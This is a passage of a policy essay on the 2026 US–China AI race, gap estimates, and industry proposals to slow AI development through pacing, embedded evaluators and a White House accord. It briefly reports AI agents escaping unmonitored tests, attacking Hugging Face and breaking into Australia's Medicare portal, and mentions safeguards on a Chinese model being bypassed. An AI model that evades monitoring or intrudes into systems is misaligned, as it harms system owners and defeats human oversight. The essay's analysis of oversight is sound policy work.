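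Racers can reply that recursive self-improvement might let the leader pull away for good, but a lasting American lead would require something that keeps China from automating its research too, such as a shortage of chips. Arbel and Tokson doubted in May 2026 that a leader could pull away for good, citing diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which makes the idea harder to dismiss, but a doubling alone would not give the United States a permanent lead. If the United States started three months ahead and only its pace doubled, then after a year China would need 15 months at its old pace to reach the American position. But if China's pace doubled three months after America's, the gap would stop growing at six months of progress at the old pace, which China could then cover in three months.

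Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that companies and countries are plainly hurrying to build AI but could be wrong that hurrying serves their interests, even purely selfish ones. She compares them to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. If the incentives are not those of a race, "we have to win" is a poor excuse for endangering other people or giving up on coordination. The comparison does not establish how likely AI is to harm those who build it, though, and a government that is 90 percent sure it would benefit may still want to go first.

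| Argument | Premise it needs | Who disputes the premise |
|---|---|---|
| The first country will dominate | Rivals cannot catch up in time | Arbel and Tokson |
| A lead buys time for safety | The leader will be far enough ahead, and willing to slow down | Katzke and Futerman on the size of the lead, Rendall and colleagues on the willingness |
| Racing brings war and loss of control | Superintelligence is decisive and governments know it | Arbel and Tokson on decisiveness, Rendall and colleagues on what governments believe |
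| There is no finish line | Self-improvement will not produce a lasting lead | Aschenbrenner |
| Going fast may hurt the racer | The builders could well lose control | Aschenbrenner, who thought alignment solvable within months |

The replies rest on opposite premises, but together they leave few conditions under which racing makes sense. A decisive advantage makes the race very dangerous, and a temporary one justifies much less risk. The case for racing is strongest in between, where a lead is large enough to matter but China neither attacks nor catches up. Whether the United States is near that position depends on how far ahead it is.

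### The surprise of DeepSeek's R1

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, thought the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. The US government had restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since 2022, which gave Americans another reason to feel secure. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1 on difficult mathematics and programming tests. R1 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download it. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

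Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that when DeepSeek's R1 came out, it was 130 days behind the best public American model. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 exactly 130 days earlier. But OpenAI had also announced o3, a much stronger model, a month before R1 came out, so R1 made China look closer than it was.

DeepSeek had already made its progress public. It released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and in December published V3, the model it built R1 from. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives V3 a combined benchmark score of 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Americans who were surprised in late January had mostly overlooked published work, so their surprise is poor evidence that racing hides progress.

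The most famous early claim about R1's cost was that DeepSeek had built the model for less than $6 million. The figure came from the technical report on V3, in which DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. This covered only V3's official training run, and DeepSeek stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. It was also far less than the cost of owning the chips and paying the staff.

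The narrow figure is believable. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. To finish in the stated time, each chip would have had to run at about a third of its maximum speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is ordinary. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000.

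The claim that R1 was much cheaper to use also held up. An analysis from January 2025, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that it rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the price. But a model's price differs from what the company spends to run it, and OpenAI may have had a large profit margin.

The claim that export controls had failed was weaker. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China and could legally sell there until October 2023. R1 was evidence that Chinese engineers could do a lot with somewhat restricted American chips, but it wasn't evidence that they could manage without American chips.

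### How far behind China is

The main 2026 estimates of the gap range from two to eight months. Raschka compares models on a general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cover only cybersecurity. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested one Chinese model in five fields and compared its findings with the developer's own.

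| Estimate | Chinese model | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including private tests | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results, as read by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Public tests chosen by DeepSeek | 2 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 3 months |

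Raschka's figure is lower than Epoch AI's partly because Chinese models have been weaker at hacking than at other work. In tests by government testers, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, completed a full exploit in none of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Distillation may be one reason. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a company that copies their models' answers would get few good examples. Raschka also measured a newer model, K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 4 November, after Epoch AI had published its estimate.

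The gap also depends on the day it is measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier on its release and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. If Chinese companies released a model 64 days behind the frontier every six months, the gap would swing between about two and eight months and average five, so reports giving any of these figures could be correct.

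The choice of tests can matter even more. On a public set of PhD-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private programming test that CAISI had built, they scored 44 and 78 percent. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and its questions can end up in the training data by accident. CAISI's figure of eight months is therefore probably a better guide to V4's abilities than DeepSeek's figure of two, especially as CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results.

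None of these estimates includes unreleased models. Unreleased American models would make the true gap longer, and unreleased Chinese ones would make it shorter. The estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they measure the gap between the two countries only if Chinese companies release the weights of their best models. If American companies are now improving their models twice as fast as in 2025, a three-month gap represents as much progress as a six-month gap did then.

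Within these limits, the United States can study its rival's products unusually well. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on Nvidia chips to find out what the model could do. Chinese companies cannot download the best American models, but they can learn a good deal by using them, as the millions of exchanges with Anthropic's models suggest. Each country knows much less about what the other has not released and what the other's government intends.

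### What China's government wants

China's official plans emphasise wide use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI Plus plan, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A country can meet such targets with cheap models that are some months old.

Rendall and colleagues find little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is racing to build superintelligence, and none of the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people with American ties created and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race. Many of them work in the technology industry, which gains from policies that favour speed. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly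 loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in the government's stated plans. DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025. The government could adopt such goals, or may already have done so in private.

Chinese companies' releases of open-weight models are better evidence of China's intentions than official plans, because the releases give rivals something useful. A government convinced that the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the rest would probably not let its companies hand their best models to Americans. But a company that is behind can use free models to win customers, and it might stop releasing them once it was ahead. In Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, the Meta researcher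 Ravid Shwartz Ziv acknowledges that outsiders do not really know why Chinese companies release open-weight models.

In November 2026 Chinese officials and party writers paid more attention to AI safety. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published that month in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

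These statements are good evidence that people close to the Chinese leadership take superintelligence seriously, but weaker evidence that China will hold back. Anthropic, for example, has warned of similar dangers while building more powerful models. Katzke and Futerman argue that a government must understand superintelligence before it has a reason to race or to sign an agreement. If they are right, the Qiushi essay makes both more plausible. Binding safety standards would be stronger evidence of restraint, because they would slow Chinese companies down.

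On the public evidence, companies in both countries are racing, and American officials say the United States is too. There is little sign so far of a Chinese state programme to reach superintelligence first.

### A missile gap in either direction

Analysts would repeat the mistake behind the missile gap if they assumed that China must have a crash programme because an American strategist in its place would want one. Excitement about a single model can encourage this assumption. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Alberto Romero wrote in *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* that the gap between Chinese and American models had fallen to zero. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated it at four months or more, and most likely six, and noted that an early measurement put the model exactly on China's existing trend line.

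Overestimating China could lead the United States to give up precautions unnecessarily. After Kimi K3 appeared, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick said that such models could make the government question whether to slow American companies with pre-release reviews. An American crash programme might also persuade China to start one, which would make the original overestimate seem correct.

Underestimating China would resemble the error of 1949, when analysts thought a shortage of uranium would hold back the Soviet bomb. Before DeepSeek released R1, many Americans expected a shortage of chips to hold back Chinese AI. If the United States underestimates China, it might plan around a lead it does not have.

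Cybersecurity has already provided a mild example. In May 2026, Dario Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that by September, about five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, but Epoch AI also found the model dangerous. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who had counted on a full year to repair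 their software would have had about half that.

People who estimate the AI gap have a stake in the answer, as the American military services did in 1960. Companies that oppose regulation benefit if China seems close. Mozilla, which promotes open models, puts the gap at about 4.4 months in a report that its technology chief described as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to lead. But because CAISI and others can run the same Chinese models, they can check each other's results in a way that the Air Force and the CIA could not.

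American analysts are therefore unlikely to make an error as large as the missile gap about models that China has released. They could still make one about secret models or China's intentions. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, analysts would lose their best evidence and would have to decide whether the companies had made a breakthrough or were just showing ordinary commercial caution.

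## The 2026 proposals to slow the race

Between July and November 2026, senior figures at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly asked for limits on the race they were in. Dario Amodei made the most detailed proposal: evaluators working inside AI companies, common rules among democracies, and an arrangement with China. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators in, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord on safety controls, but none of these commitments yet limits how fast a company can develop AI.

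### How insiders came to ask for restraint

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the first proposal on 14 July, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He wrote in his essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that AI developers were locked in an intense commercial and geopolitical race, and that the technology was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. OpenAI's agents had finished their attack on Hugging Face the day before, but the public did not yet know about it, so the essay was not a response to it.

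Hassabis wanted the United States to set up a standards body, funded mostly by industry, like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Any model that scored above certain thresholds on benchmarks chosen by the body would count as a frontier model. Developers would at first volunteer such models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones that developers could not train for. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies "if deemed necessary", though Hassabis did not explain what would make one necessary or how it would work.

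The September warnings were more urgent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes *An Alien Mind*, a blog post that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 6 September. Pachocki thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

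Pachocki's warning came three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so a sceptic could read it as advertising how powerful the company's technology was. That explanation does not fit Coxon, who was giving up his job, and it fits Hubinger poorly, since few companies would advertise that they have no plan. Their statements are good evidence that people inside the companies felt pressure to go faster than they thought safe. They are weaker evidence that racing hides progress, because these insiders believed they understood the danger and saw their companies hurrying anyway.

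### Amodei's reasons and his three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up from about October 2025. Amodei may have been describing a further jump, or he may have recognised the change months after it began.

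His second reason was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not explain how he arrived at these figures. The attack is a better argument for monitoring than for slower progress, since OpenAI could have monitored those tests without delaying its research by much. It supports slowing down mainly because it showed that a leading developer could overlook a serious problem for weeks, and each week that a problem goes unnoticed is more dangerous when progress is faster.

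Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

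His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors who work inside large banks are the precedent.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
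3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI said they agreed with Amodei, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Their agreement committed them to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Sam Altman went further, promising that OpenAI would also give evaluators the same access as employees.

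### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also thinks a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, strongly agrees on both points.

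The speed limit is the most specific of the five. A newly trained model that advances the frontier would have to wait before it could help build later ones, which would give people time to study it. This is Amodei's remedy for full recursive self-improvement, in which a model would build its successor without human involvement. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post from Freedom Bunker, reports that he compares the remedy to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it.

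Suppose that researchers keep using the previous model during such a wait, and that the new one would have made them either 20 percent faster or twice as fast. The table gives the time they lose, meaning how long they would need with the new model to do the missed work. It also gives the most model generations that could follow one another in a year if each had to help build the next and training took no time.

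| Waiting period | Time lost if the new model makes research 20% faster | Time lost if it makes research twice as fast | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days | 4 |

The rule therefore slows progress only a little while new models are slightly better at research than old ones, and much more once each model greatly speeds up the work, which is sensible for a speed limit. But Anthropic's 14 days would still allow 26 generations a year, which is extremely fast, so the limit would do little to contain a real intelligence explosion.

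Another advantage is that enforcing a wait doesn't require measuring the pace of progress, which estimates like METR's do imprecisely. An evaluator with access to a company's records can much more easily find out when the company finished training a model and when staff first used it for research.

The rule would still need careful definitions. A company that updates one model continuously could claim that it never finishes a new one. The exemption for safety research could also become a loophole, because work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too.

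### Which companies have evaluators inside

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all safety-relevant information because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic is instead trying to reduce outsiders' ignorance by letting evaluators learn nearly as much about its systems as it knows and publish their conclusions.

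According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a reprint of a Reuters story, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations.

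| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine control over them | Six people for four months, with access limited to the task |
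| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | First phase covers that run only |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have promised to use outside auditors or evaluators under the White House accord, but they can keep that promise without having them work inside the company.

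OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Anthropic's with METR. The non-profit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on each request for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential. That right matters because readers who know what an evaluator could not see can judge how far to trust the conclusion.

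The evaluators' independence is still in question, since each company chooses its own evaluators. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

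A more practical worry is team size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. Big banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people were enough for useful work on narrow questions, as METR's small team produced the best available estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. But a team of that size could easily miss an incident that nobody inside the company had noticed, such as the Medicare breach.

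### The White House accord and the hotline

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that it asks of each company:

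- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as deployment, and prevent them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

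The first layer would have been useful in July, when OpenAI was not monitoring the tests its agents escaped from. The fourth could help with warnings that never reach senior managers. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply even if one tested its models far more thoroughly than the other. The accord also does not call for anyone to slow down.

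The accord has had some effect. ITPro reported that OpenAI presented its agreements with the four evaluators as support for its commitments under the accord. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord allows for turning the measures into law later.

In September the White House also took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American agent broke into a Chinese ministry's website, as OpenAI's did with Australia's Medicare portal, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government, and a prompt call could persuade them otherwise. But the company would first have to notice what its agent had done, which took OpenAI weeks in the Australian case. Nor would either government learn from incident reports how far ahead the other's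 unreleased models were.

### Collusion, self-interest and continued releases

Competition law makes the second step of Amodei's plan difficult. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, because customers then pay more for less. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models could look very similar. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". He also writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage, but a critic could object that cartels also protect their members' commercial advantage.

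The best reply is that governments can impose the rule themselves. If Congress set a waiting period for every company, it would not be a private agreement, and an agency answerable to the public could extend or abolish it. Hassabis's standards body would have federal oversight for a similar reason. Agreeing on how to test for dangerous abilities would probably also carry less legal risk for companies than agreeing on release dates. Until Congress acts, however, the private agreements most likely to slow the race are also the most likely to be illegal.

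Another objection is that the leading companies would profit from regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only companies with large legal teams could cope with the rules, and that these companies would write the rules themselves and shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about the officials who would have the power to stop it. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* points out that Hassabis's proposal partly answers the concern about newcomers by exempting start-ups and academics whose models are not at the frontier. But a newcomer would lose the exemption once it caught up and became a threat to the leaders. Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer, because a government that can delay any frontier model could use this power to punish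 a company it dislikes.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, suspects nearly the opposite. He says technology companies have long supported rules in public while paying lobbyists to fight them, and cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. If strict rules simply benefited the leading companies, OpenAI would have had little reason to oppose these audits. Companies may want rules that bind their rivals but oppose those that mainly bind themselves, so their lobbying is better evidence of their intentions than their executives' writing.

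The companies also kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had warned in July that progress was outpacing understanding, and a Google employee had described early signs of recursive self-improvement in September. Anthropic released two new models three weeks before Part 2. The warnings may still have been sincere. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the companies believe they face a collective action problem, and a company in that position can honestly ask for a rule and still hurry until there is one. But the releases do show that public agreement among chief executives did little to change the pressure on them.

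Investors add to that pressure. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's first essay, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were then preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, which would reduce the pressure on the company to impress shareholders.

### Whether slowing down would help China

On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He thought nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. Amodei also opposes a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but he proposes a slowdown combined with measures to hold China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists these as restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the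 theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation.

The share of the American lead that a slowdown would use up depends on how large the lead is. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the estimates from late 2026 are mostly lower. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead but only a fifth of a seven-month one. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Amodei says one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, but a slowdown that long would exceed any current estimate of the lead. The United States could slow down that much and stay ahead only if China also slowed down, or if chip restrictions held China back far more than they have so far.

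This puts the second and third steps in tension. China would have to trust the United States enough to slow down with it, while the United States deliberately kept China behind. The Decoder compared Amodei's June essay to a Cold War playbook because it treated cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies walled off from autocracies. A Chinese official could reasonably read the September plan the same way, as an attempt to make a temporary lead permanent.

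Amodei argues in his defence that the third step does seek an agreement with China, and that a country with a secure lead has time to be careful. The Toda Peace Institute, responding to the June proposals, argues that if the danger is as large as he says, a coalition of democracies cannot manage it alone. It proposes a United Nations process on how to verify frontier AI, using arms-control methods that work between countries that distrust each other. This process would be more acceptable to China than rules written in Washington, but it would almost certainly take longer than the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei expects much more dangerous agents.

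### Those who want a ban

Some critics think these proposals are far too weak. Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complained that Hassabis proposed a standards body to find out whether models were dangerous but no plan for what to do if they were. Soares also thought Hassabis had glossed over how much experts disagree, since some put the chance of total catastrophe at about 5 percent and others at 50 percent or more. Another critic, Aaron Scher, called the proposal "far too little too late".

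This disagreement about probability explains much of the disagreement about policy. Suppose two extra years of alignment research would halve the risk. Someone who put the risk at 5 percent would now put it at 2.5 percent and might decide that the benefits of AI justify it, while someone who started at 50 percent would still face 25 percent and want to stop. A person who doubts that two years would help has even less reason to accept pacing. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so he and his critics disagree more about the facts than about what to do in the worst case.

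In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal department for AI. Reason objected that it would make some of today's AI illegal. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. This ban is close to Amodei's fourth principle, but he would only slow AI's part in building its successors, while a ban might end it.

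A ban that worked would remove the prize companies are racing for, which pacing does not do. But an American ban would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and Martin reports a widespread belief in the industry that somebody will eventually build whatever is possible. A ban would also need at least as much verification as pacing, since a company that secretly broke it would have no legal competitors.

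### Reducing the pressure or only revealing it

Most of what companies and governments have done so far has improved what participants know but barely changed their incentives. Embedded evaluators can make a company more confident that its rival is testing properly. But under Askell and colleagues' condition for cooperation, this confidence does not help if the company does better by hurrying whatever its rival does.

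A speed limit, a compulsory test before release and liability for carelessness would relieve the pressure to race, because they all reduce the reward for hurrying. Once that reward is smaller, a company's confidence in its rivals starts to matter, and evaluators could provide it. The accord, the hotline and the evaluators could make such rules work but are poor substitutes for them. Evaluators may change the incentives a little on their own, because a company they catch breaking its promises could lose staff and customers.

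Better knowledge could also make the race worse. In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu and their colleagues, rivals that learn they are almost level can cut safety in response, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could learn how close they are before either company does. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators partly because they may also work for other companies. It also says that METR's team there cannot share what it learns, even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

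These barriers stop technical secrets from leaking, but publishing a conclusion can have a similar effect to a leak. In November, METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, so OpenAI and Google learned it too. They may have hurried in response, but there is no public evidence that they did, and Anthropic had already published a slightly lower estimate itself.

Openness can still be worth this danger if it lets companies hold back together, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model that usually depends on detecting cheating quickly. The current assessments are slow by this standard. A company that began racing in secret at the start of a four-month assessment could keep its lead even if the final report exposed it.

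Evaluators could reduce both problems by publishing within days whether a company has observed its waiting period, and telling only a regulator how capable the waiting model is. A rival deciding whether to hold back needs to know promptly about the company's compliance, but does not need to know the model's capabilities. METR's terms with Anthropic seem to allow this, since METR can publish findings about the company's practices without approval. Transluce's terms with OpenAI do not allow it to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a waiting period would apply to many of those models first.
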